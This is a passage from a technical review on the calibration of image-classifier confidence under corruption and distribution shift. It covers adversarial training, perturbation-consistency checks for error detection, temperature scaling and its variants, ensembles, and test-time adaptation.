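The claim in the study's title, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, is better supported. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had lower average confidence in their wrong answers, both on clean images and under every type of corruption tested at severity 4. But most of them also had lower confidence in their right answers.

This can make calibration worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a conventional model is right on 95% of clean images, with an average confidence of 98% on its right answers and 75% on its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 96.9%, so it is overconfident by about 2 points. An adversarially trained model is right on 87%, with an average confidence of 70% on its right answers and 45% on its wrong ones. Its confidence on wrong answers is far lower, but its overall confidence is 66.8%, so it is underconfident by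 about 20 points.

The second model might still look better calibrated on corrupted images because it starts out underconfident, like the ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested.

Grabinski and colleagues write that adversarially trained models are consistently less overconfident than conventional ones but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. Hesse and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error on clean images among 326 classifiers.

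Error detection gives a mixed result as well. Here are the AUROC values for two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Clean | PGD attack | Squares attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, conventional | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained, with improved pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
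| Wide ResNet, conventional | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained, with learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Under PGD, the conventional networks tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On clean images, however, their confidence was better for detecting errors than that of the networks trained for robustness. The same was true on ImageNet, where the conventional ResNet-50 also classified more clean images correctly (76.1%, compared with 53.8% to 63.9% for three adversarially trained ResNet-50s).

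The two modified designs change how the network shrinks its internal images ("pooling") and the function each unit applies to its input ("activation"). They improved error detection over ordinary adversarial training in all three columns. But Grabinski and colleagues found that either change made only a marginal difference on corrupted images.

The paper is inconsistent about corruptions. According to one passage, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models detected their errors better on corrupted images, but according to the discussion, the two groups did equally well. In the detailed results, the adversarially trained models did better on average, but not for fog, brightness, contrast or saturation, which change the image's colours or tones. This is plausible because the attacks used in training can change each pixel only slightly, whereas heavy fog changes large areas a lot. These results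 give a developer preparing a camera system for fog little reason to expect that adversarial training will make its confidence more reliable.

### How far an attacker can move the confidence

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Making the model less confident on many images could overwhelm the people who review uncertain cases, and making it more confident could let a doubtful image pass without review. Ledda and colleagues describe earlier attacks that made right answers look doubtful and wrong answers look certain while leaving every predicted class unchanged. Such attacks don't affect accuracy, so a test of adversarial robustness that measures only accuracy would miss them.

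They measure a model's exposure by its uncertainty span, which is the range of uncertainty that an attacker can produce for an image with changes of limited size. Uncertainty here means the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(f(x)) = -\sum_{c} f_c(x)\ln f_c(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. A wide span of entropy means an attacker could make the model's prediction for the same picture either confident or uncertain.

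Ledda and colleagues conclude from theory and from tests of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that adversarial training narrows this span, even though nobody designed it to. This fits the training objective, which penalises any small image change that sharply lowers the probability of the correct class, so the probabilities vary less around each training image.

A narrow span makes confidence harder to manipulate but doesn't make it correct. For example, a model that puts 60% confidence in its prediction for every image, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, has a span of zero. If it is right 87% of the time, its confidence is still 27 points too low. Qin and colleagues report, however, that a model's confidence tends to be poorly calibrated on individual images that are easy to attack.

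### Calibration as a route to robustness

In *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues argued in 2021 for a link in the opposite direction. If a model is calibrated separately in several training domains, such as different hospitals, they expect it to rely on features that will also work in a new one. For a model $f$ that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label $Y$, the condition is

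$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\ E = e) = p \quad\text{for every training domain } e$$

Once someone knows the model's prediction, knowing the domain $E$ must add nothing about the label.

Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, and both animals are equally common everywhere. It could use the animal's shape or the background. Each entry in this invented example shows how often that cue alone gives the right answer.

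| Domain | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90% | 80% |
| Second training domain | 70% | 80% |
| New domain | 20% | 80% |

The background predicts the label correctly for 90% of pictures in one training domain and 70% in the other. A model that uses only the background and always states 80% confidence is therefore calibrated on an equal mix of the two, but it is underconfident by 10 points in the first domain and overconfident by 10 points in the second. No single confidence level would be calibrated in both. A model that uses shape is right 80% of the time in each domain, so stating 80% confidence is calibrated in both. It stays as accurate and calibrated in the new domain, where the background model is usually wrong.

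The example works because the background's reliability differs between the training domains. If it were 80% in both, calibration could not distinguish the two models. Wald and colleagues prove their result for simplified models with linear predictions and normally distributed features, and the proof requires enough domains, with enough variation between them, to expose all the unstable features. Accuracy still has to be a separate goal, because a model that ignores the picture and always predicts 50% is also calibrated in every domain in this example.

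The experiments used coloured digits and four datasets from WILDS, a collection built around real differences such as those between hospitals. Training or adjusting models to be calibrated in every training domain improved their performance in unseen domains. This supports using calibration as a training signal when data from several domains are available, but ordinary calibration on one clean test set doesn't meet the requirement of calibration in every training domain.

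The argument only partly applies to corruptions. It covers cues whose meaning changes from place to place, but noise or blur can make even a stable cue harder to read. If heavy noise reduced the reliability of shape from 80% to 60%, the shape model would become overconfident by 20 points unless its confidence also fell. Training domains with several levels of noise might teach the model to lower its confidence as noise increases, but two sets of clear photographs would not.

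### Randomness inside the network

A newer line of work adds randomness to the network instead of changing the images. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) combined this randomness with feedback connections, which carry signals from the last layer back to the first. The work came from Markus Siegel's group in Tübingen and has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*, according to idw's *Brain research* (2026).

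Their networks had three convolutional layers and processed each image for ten time steps, giving an answer at every step. The networks with feedback and those without it had nearly the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.6 million. Half the networks of each type trained with dropout, which switched off each unit with 50% probability. The group trained several copies of each version, so a lucky random start was less likely to decide the result.

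All versions reached about 70% accuracy on clean images. Under random noise, feedback without dropout made the networks less accurate than those without feedback. With dropout, feedback made them more accurate, and the networks with both were the most accurate of all as the noise increased and under stronger adversarial attacks. Greco and colleagues conclude that feedback alone doesn't confer robustness, although in their own results feedback helped even without dropout at high attack strengths.

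In the noise test, the software drew new noise at each of the ten steps. A network that combines information over time can average some of this noise away, which it couldn't do with an ordinary noisy photograph. Both types of network could do this, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the results may overstate how well they would cope with such a photograph.

Greco and colleagues measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, but mainly to decide when a network should stop and answer. The network answered at the first step where entropy fell below a threshold, which they chose to best balance speed and accuracy. Networks with feedback and dropout answered about twice as fast as those with neither, but their accuracy was roughly 10% lower.

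The best threshold was highest for the networks with both features, which the paper interprets as a more "cautious" strategy. That interpretation is doubtful because a higher threshold lets a network answer while it is still *more* uncertain. The paper doesn't report calibration error or test whether entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. Dropout improved calibration under shift in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but there it stayed on during testing. In the Tübingen networks it was part of training, so the earlier result is weak evidence about whether their confidence falls enough when noise makes them wrong.

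## Does a prediction's stability show whether it is right?

One way to check a classifier's answer is to alter the image slightly in several ways and run the classifier on each copy. The share of copies that get a different answer measures doubt about that prediction. This requires no labels, so an operator can compute it while a system is in use. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) proposed the idea, on the hypothesis that right answers are less likely than wrong ones to change when an image is altered in natural ways. A follow-up, *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019), detected errors from the difference between a network's probabilities for the original image and for the altered one.

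Measuring stability requires running the network again on each altered copy of the image, while softmax confidence is available from the first run. The extra runs are worthwhile only if stability helps identify errors that confidence does not.

### When stability and confidence differ

Take a network with two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of its answer minus the other logit. Its confidence depends on $m$ alone:

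$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Now add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel. If the network is close to linear around the image, the new margin is

$$m(x+\varepsilon) \approx m + \nabla m \cdot \varepsilon$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ lists how strongly each pixel affects the margin, and $g$ is its length. The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $sg$. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero, which has probability

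$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s\,g}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With $m = 2$ and $s = 1$, the confidence is 0.88 for any gradient $g$, but the answer flips on 2% of noisy copies if $g = 1$ and on 31% if $g = 4$.

If every image had the same $g$, the flip probability would rank images in the same order as confidence, and the extra runs would add nothing to error detection. Variation in $g$ helps only if wrong answers tend to have steeper gradients than right answers with the same margin, because a steep gradient shows that an answer is fragile, and a fragile answer can still be right.

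In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) extended the formula to many classes, where noise can move an image across several class boundaries at once. They found that softmax confidence was a poor estimate of how often noise leaves an answer unchanged. Stability therefore provides information that confidence doesn't, but this result doesn't show whether that information helps to find errors.

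Counting flips directly is slow. If the true flip probability is 31%, an estimate from ten noisy copies is typically off by about 15 percentage points. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image for a stable count, which took 20 minutes for 50 images on a graphics processor. The formula took two seconds, but it gets less accurate as the noise grows and the linear approximation fails.

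### Images that are easy to attack

In 2021, Qin, Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of sensitivity using attacks instead of random noise (*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*). For each test image, they searched for the smallest pixel change that altered the network's answer. In the linear case this distance is $m/g$, which combines the same two quantities as the flip probability. They sorted the images by distance into ten equal groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each.

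On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally larger in groups that were easier to attack, although the most easily attacked group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero where attacks needed the largest changes.

This pattern doesn't show that distance helps predict accuracy once confidence is known. Confidence and accuracy both rose with distance, so the groups of easily attacked images also had lower confidence. If a network is overconfident mainly at moderate confidence, sorting by distance would produce the same pattern even if distance added no information. A proper test would compare images with equal confidence and different distances.

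Qin and colleagues used the distances to improve training. Their method, AR-AdaLS, is a form of label smoothing that softens the labels by a different amount in each of ten groups of training images. The label gives the correct class a probability $q_r$ in group $r$, starting at 1, and divides the rest equally among all the other classes. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence and accuracy on validation images that are about as easy to attack, and updates

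$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \alpha\,(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the network is overconfident on a group, that group's labels become softer. The training images themselves stay unaltered, unlike in adversarial training.

The table gives the average ECE on corrupted images. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
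|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 0.140 | – |
| Label smoothing | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 0.096 | – | 0.080 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | – | 0.042 |

Dividing the images by ease of attack clearly helped, since the same procedure with a single group did worse on both datasets tested. The benefit of AR-AdaLS over simpler corrections is less certain, because temperature scaling did as well on CIFAR-100 with only one fitted number. Repeating the attacks throughout training lowered the error of AR-AdaLS on CIFAR-100 to 0.132 but required much more computation.

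Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images was nearly the same with ordinary training (52.0%) and AR-AdaLS (52.2%). AR-AdaLS therefore improved calibration by changing the model's confidences, with almost no gain in robustness.

### Consistency compared with softmax confidence

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) made the comparison at equal margins that the earlier work lacked. Kalita and Singh made six copies of each image, each with one mild change: a 2-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a small blur or JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six copies for which the model gives its original answer. Their consistency score averages label stability with 1 minus the mean change in confidence. If the answer stays the same for five copies and confidence changes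 by 0.05 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.95)/2 = 0.89.

They prove that a change can flip an answer only if

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where $m$ is now the margin over the closest rival class and $\Delta$ is the movement of the logits. With a margin of 2, for instance, the cheapest flip lowers the winning logit by 1 and raises its rival by 1, a movement of length $\sqrt{2}$. The first run already gives the margin, so consistency can add information only through the movement. It adds nothing if right and wrong answers with the same clean logits move in the same way.

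Among clean images with similar margins, how much a prediction moves when the image is perturbed barely indicates whether it is right. Kalita and Singh sorted the images from 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The full comparison covered 201 runs on CIFAR-10, another set of everyday photographs, pictures of scenes, and retinal scans. Here are the average AUROC values for error detection on clean images:

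| Models | Runs | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CNNs, new last layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers, new last layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs, new last layer | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

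Consistency did worse in every family and made prediction 8 to 15 times slower. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, where a second check would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, although each run had only about 15 errors in this group. Adding stability to a model that already used confidence and margin changed the AUROC by about 0.001.

The inequality can also be used to predict stability from a single run. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the logits on a set of unlabelled images and derived a threshold from the largest movements. Any new image with a margin above the threshold counts as stable. They set a 5% limit on the rate of images that pass and then flip. The actual rate was 0.02%, and 23% of images passed. The networks were right on 98.9% of the images that passed and 82.6% of the others. But fewer than 1% of corrupted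 CIFAR-10 images passed.

### Noisy images

Consistency did better when the image itself was noisy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's for the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower for blur. Over all 19 corruptions, consistency did slightly worse than softmax confidence. Noise also made the networks overconfident by 38 points on average, more than any other kind of corruption.

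A slight blur was the most useful single change, reaching 0.878 under noise compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

Kalita and Singh then fitted a model that combined consistency with confidence. Under noise, consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the model was fitted on labelled images with the same corruption, by 0.067 when it was fitted on other kinds of noise, and by only 0.002 when it was fitted on blur, weather and digital corruptions. They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that developers have already observed and labelled. Their results are a little more favourable, because the plain score and the blur check beat the margin under noise without any fitting. An operator would need to know that the images are noisy to use either one, but would not need to know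 the right answers. Blur was identified as the best check only after the results were known, so it still needs testing on new data.

Consistency was also better than confidence for detecting attacked images. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but far fewer of those attacks changed the model's prediction.

### Stable errors and the choice of perturbation

The retinal scans show that a wrong answer can be stable. A pretrained ResNet-18 with a new last layer classified 63% of the scans correctly, yet it kept its answer on 91% of altered copies. It recognised only 12% of scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), and its errors on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

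Part of the cause was that drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans, so the models had learned to favour more common classes. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training pictures of birds and cats. The network then classified 9% of birds and cats correctly, but its predictions for them were still 82% stable.

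The score also depends on which changes the tester picks and how strong they are. JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the pretrained CNNs' answers on CIFAR-10 but 3.2% on the larger scene pictures. The 2-degree rotation left the retinal scans unchanged because they are only 28 pixels wide, so every pixel moved by less than half a pixel and the software rounds to the nearest one. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, raising all six changes to their highest strength lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

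The choice of noise strength matters even more if we read agreement as the probability that the answer is right. In the two-class example with $m = 2$ and $g = 1$, 98% of copies agree with the original answer at $s = 1$ and 69% at $s = 4$. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so agreement can match accuracy only if the noise happens to have a suitable strength.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, use agreement as confidence for models that keep adjusting themselves to corrupted images while in use. They perturb the average and spread of each channel in an early layer, which they treat as the image's style. If 18 of 20 perturbed versions keep the original answer, the initial confidence is 90%. They report that this lowered ECE by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods. They treat what remains after removing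 the average and spread as the content, and perturbing that instead gave more than four times the calibration error than perturbing the style. Agreement becomes unreliable if the model starts to rely on style, so they reduce the confidence when they detect signs of this.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, perturb the model's probabilities instead of the image. They measure how much of the model's joint distribution of inputs and classes could be wrong before its answer changes. If $d$ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the two likeliest classes, the answer stays the same for errors up to $d/(1+d)$. Suppose two inputs both have class probabilities of 80% and 20%, but one input has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.01. The tolerable errors are then 5.7% and 0.6%. The score adds information to confidence because it also reflects how rare the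 input is. Their experiments used a simple classifier on synthetic data with four features. A standard image classifier doesn't model the probability of its input, which the score requires.

### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation makes several altered copies of an image and averages the model's predicted probabilities across them. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, 60% and 55% on three copies, the label is perfectly stable, but the average is 68%. The average reflects how confident each prediction was, while a count of the labels does not. The averaged prediction's confidence can never exceed the average confidence on the individual copies, so the method tends to reduce overconfidence but can make an underconfident model even less confident.

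Averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image was the only perturbation-based score that beat softmax confidence on clean images in Kalita and Singh's tests. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence. For the thirteen mixed designs, both scored 0.865, while agreement among the same kind of copies scored 0.742.

Averaging can also make a model much less accurate and its confidence less reliable. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four models on three sets of medical images, using 50 copies with random flips, small rotations, crops, blur and colour changes. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and for a ResNet-18 on tissue images it fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The exception was a ResNet-18 on skin lesions, where accuracy rose by 1.6 points and ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.039. For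 a small convolutional network on blood cells, ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136.

These were difficult conditions for the method. The images were only 28 pixels wide, the models had trained only on unaltered pictures, and the average left out the original image. Averaging cancels random differences between copies, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. Medeiros writes that more copies made the losses worse, but in the detailed results the largest drop, up to 43 points, came with a single altered copy, and adding more copies partly reversed it.

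Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network using averages stored during training. Altered images have different averages, so the stored ones no longer fit. With ten copies plus the original, re-estimating the averages from altered images reduced the ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 to 1.3 points. The same correction lowered accuracy on tissue images.

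## What keeps confidence calibrated on shifted inputs?

A model's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, so the simplest way to reduce overconfidence is to shrink all the gaps by the same factor. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

### One temperature for every image

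With two classes, a margin of 2 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. A temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 doubles the margin and raises the confidence to 0.98. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy are the same at every temperature.

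Developers fit $T$ on labelled images that the network did not train on, choosing the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. Suppose a network has a margin of 2 on every clean image and classifies 80% of them correctly. The best confidence is then 80%, which requires $2/T = \ln 4$, or a temperature of about 1.44. If fog reduces every margin to 1.5 and accuracy to 60%, the fitted temperature gives a confidence of 74%, which is 14 points too high. This is still better than the 82% the network would have given without the correction, but the right temperature for this fog is 3.7, which developers could not have determined from the clean images.

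A temperature fitted on clean images can also make calibration worse. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) tested this on ImageNet photographs that had been partly blacked out or blurred. Software that explains a model's predictions often alters images this way to find out which parts of the image a prediction depends on. The table gives the largest calibration error across all perturbation strengths. This error is a divergence between the stated probabilities and the actual class frequencies, so the figures are not comparable with expected calibration error (ECE).

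| Model | Perturbation | Uncorrected | One temperature from clean images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Blacked out | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | Blacked out | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | Blacked out | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | Blacked out | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | Blurred | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer | Blurred | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

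The temperature fitted on clean images more than halved the ResNet's calibration error but increased the transformer's under both perturbations. The transformer may have been underconfident on clean images, in which case the correction would have raised its confidence, as it did for EVA in the tests by Hekler and colleagues.

### A temperature for each strength

The last column of the table shows ReCalX, a method from an earlier paper by the same group, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025). It divides the perturbation strengths into ten equal ranges, such as 0 to 10% of the image blacked out, and fits a separate temperature for each range. In the tests, each range had ten perturbed versions of each of 200 labelled photographs, so each temperature was fitted on 2,000 images. When the model later receives a perturbed image, the software applies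 the temperature for that strength. The largest calibration error of the image models fell by 80% to 97%.

Calibration error tended to grow as more of the image was removed, but the ResNet-50 was worst calibrated when only a little was missing. A simpler rule, such as raising the temperature steadily with the strength of the perturbation, would therefore not always have worked.

ReCalX requires the strength of the perturbation as an input. That strength is known here because the same software blacks out the pixels, but a camera does not record the density of the fog in front of it. The results show that a suitable temperature can remove most of the calibration error on perturbed images, but finding that temperature is harder when the perturbation is unknown.

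### Reading the shift from the image

Several methods try to keep confidence calibrated on shifted inputs by setting the temperature from the network's response to each image. Roschewitz and colleagues describe and test two of them.

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares an image's embedding with those of familiar images at several layers of the network. If even the nearest neighbours are far away, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the method raises the temperature. It can be added to temperature scaling or another correction. It can only help if the embedding changes when the image degrades, but in the satellite-image study, cloud hardly changed the geospatial models' embeddings, so a distance measure might have treated cloudy images as familiar.

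Energy-based calibration, published by Kim and Kwon in 2024, uses a number that the softmax discards:

$$E(z) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same 84% confidence as logits of 2, 0 and −1, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies differ, at −4.17 and −2.17. If wrong answers typically have small logits, energy can identify a doubtful prediction that has the same confidence as a sound one.

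The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified images and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images and of images unrelated to the task. Each new image then gets its own temperature:

$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(E) + \theta_2 P_2(E)$$

Here $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the values that minimise the squared error of the probabilities. When both are positive, an energy typical of right answers lowers the temperature, and one typical of wrong answers raises it.

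### Unrelated images in the calibration data

The benefit might come from the unrelated images rather than the energy. To test this, Roschewitz and colleagues used the same images with ordinary temperature scaling. They labelled each image, taken from a collection of textures such as fabrics and surfaces, as equally likely to belong to every class, then fitted the temperature on the clean images and the textures together.

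Suppose one texture is added for every ten clean images, and the network with 80% accuracy and a margin of 2 on clean images has the same margin on textures. The ideal confidence on a texture is 50%, so the best single value for the mixture is (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1, or 77%. The temperature rises from 1.44 to 1.63. Confidence on the foggy images falls from 74% to 71%, which is closer to the true 60%, but the network is now underconfident by 3 points on clean images. This happens because one temperature applies to every image, so lowering confidence on foggy images also lowers it on clean ones.

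### Why averaging networks lowers confidence

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar images but constrains their answers much less on unfamiliar ones, so they disagree more often on those. If three networks all give "cat" 90%, the average is 90%. If fog makes one of them switch to 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", the average for "cat" falls to 63%, even though each network is as confident as before.

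Ensembles don't protect against overconfidence when their networks make the same mistake. If three networks each classify a foggy image of a cat as a dog with 90% confidence, the ensemble also predicts a dog with 90% confidence.

Averaging can also make good calibration worse. An ensemble's averaged prediction, like an average over altered copies of an image, is never more confident than its members are on average, but it is often more accurate. Three calibrated networks that are each right 70% of the time might form an ensemble with 75% accuracy and 65% confidence, which is underconfident by 10 points. Roschewitz and colleagues cite two 2021 papers that support this. Wu and Gales gave theoretical reasons why calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble, and Rahaman and Thiery found that ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. This is consistent with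 the good results of ensembles under strong corruption in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, because a model that starts out underconfident has an advantage when a shift lowers its accuracy.

### A test with 420 models

Most research on calibration under shift has relied on simulated corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues instead used eight tasks in which the shifted images came from other hospitals, scanners, places or kinds of picture.

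| Task | Classes | Clean images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Some kinds of each living thing | Other kinds |
| Entity30 | 30 | Some kinds within each broad category | Other kinds |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Training locations | Other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| Breast density | 4 | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners, and a different type of image |
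| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | EyePACS collection | Messidor and Aptos collections |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

In one study, researchers trained six network designs from scratch for each task and fine-tuned four foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. Repeating this with five training losses produced 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. They then applied ten recalibration methods to the models.

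Two of the losses use methods that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing replaces the label $y$ with

$$\tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ was 0.05 in this study. With ten classes, the correct class gets 95.5% and each of the others 0.5%. Entropy regularisation leaves the label alone and adds a reward for spreading the probabilities:

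$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and $\alpha$ was 0.1. On a two-class training image that the network can fit perfectly, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 100%. With entropy regularisation, the loss is lowest at 99.995%; with label smoothing, at 97.5%; and with both, at about 96%. The remaining losses were the ordinary loss, the combination of entropy regularisation and label smoothing, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies with high probability.

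Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best calibrated confidence on shifted images. Among the models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method alone was as consistent. The choice of loss made no consistent difference to accuracy, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

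After recalibration, this advantage disappeared, and no loss consistently did better than the ordinary one. Methods whose calibration data included the textures had the lowest errors on shifted images in all eight tasks, even though pictures of surfaces have nothing to do with mammograms or chest X-rays. When both methods used the textures, energy-based calibration did no better than temperature scaling, so its earlier success probably came more from the unrelated images than from the energy.

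This benefit may be slightly overstated. Roschewitz and colleagues chose one texture for every ten clean images because that ratio gave a good balance between calibration on clean and shifted images, so results on the shifted images influenced the choice. A developer without shifted images could not tune the ratio this way.

Density-aware calibration helped substantially on the mammograms, made some methods worse on the tissue slides, and did little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

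Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on shifted images than models trained from scratch, regardless of which correction was applied afterward. A further test separated the effect of pretraining from that of model size. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, but a vision transformer pretrained with DINO v2 was better calibrated than one of the same size without pretraining. Recalibrating with textures still improved the fine-tuned models, and temperature scaling with textures gave them the best average calibration across clean and shifted images on six of the eight tasks.

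In the study, ensembles of three randomly chosen models from the same task were better calibrated on shifted images than single models, regardless of the recalibration method. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted images when applied before averaging the models' predictions, but better on most clean sets when applied after. This may be because averaging calibrated models tends to produce an underconfident ensemble. The overconfidence caused by a shift offsets this underconfidence, unless scaling after averaging has already removed it.

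Adding textures often made the calibration of ensembles worse on both clean and shifted images. Ensembling and adding textures each reduce confidence, so together they may reduce it too much.

The improvements on shifted images often had a price on clean ones:

| Choice | Effect on shifted images | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Textures in the calibration data, training from scratch | Lowest errors on all 8 tasks | Trade-off on 5 of 8 |
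| Smoothing and entropy regularisation, foundation models, no recalibration | Best calibrated on 6 of 8 | Worse on 3 of those 6 |
| Smoothing and entropy regularisation, ensembles, no recalibration | Better than ordinary training on all 8 | Worse on 5 of 8 |
| Temperature scaling before averaging instead of after | Lower ECE on all shifted sets | Higher ECE on 5 of 8 |

Whether better calibration on shifted images justifies underconfidence on ordinary ones depends on how often the system will encounter a shift. If it operates in fog on three days a year, its users would get underconfident predictions on all the other days.

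These are the most realistic tests of recalibration described so far. Unlike with simulated corruption, however, the share of each class also changed between the clean and shifted images in four of the tasks, which can cause miscalibration by itself. The study measured ECE and the Brier score, but not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Methods that give each image its own temperature could change that ranking considerably, for better or worse.

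### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation is meant to reduce the errors themselves by continually adjusting some of the model's parameters to the unlabelled images it receives. Many of these methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions. A two-class prediction of 80% has an entropy of 0.50 and one of 95% has an entropy of 0.20, so raising the confidence from 80% to 95% lowers the entropy whether the answer is right or wrong. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that minimising entropy when adapting vision-language models lowered it for correct and incorrect predictions alike.

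Test-time adaptation can damage calibration on corrupted images. When Nam and colleagues ran TENT, a common adaptation method, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the calibration error tripled as the model adapted. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet-C of 5.3% without adaptation, 12.6% with TENT, and between 8.7% and 14.6% with three other methods. Calibration tended to worsen as accuracy improved.

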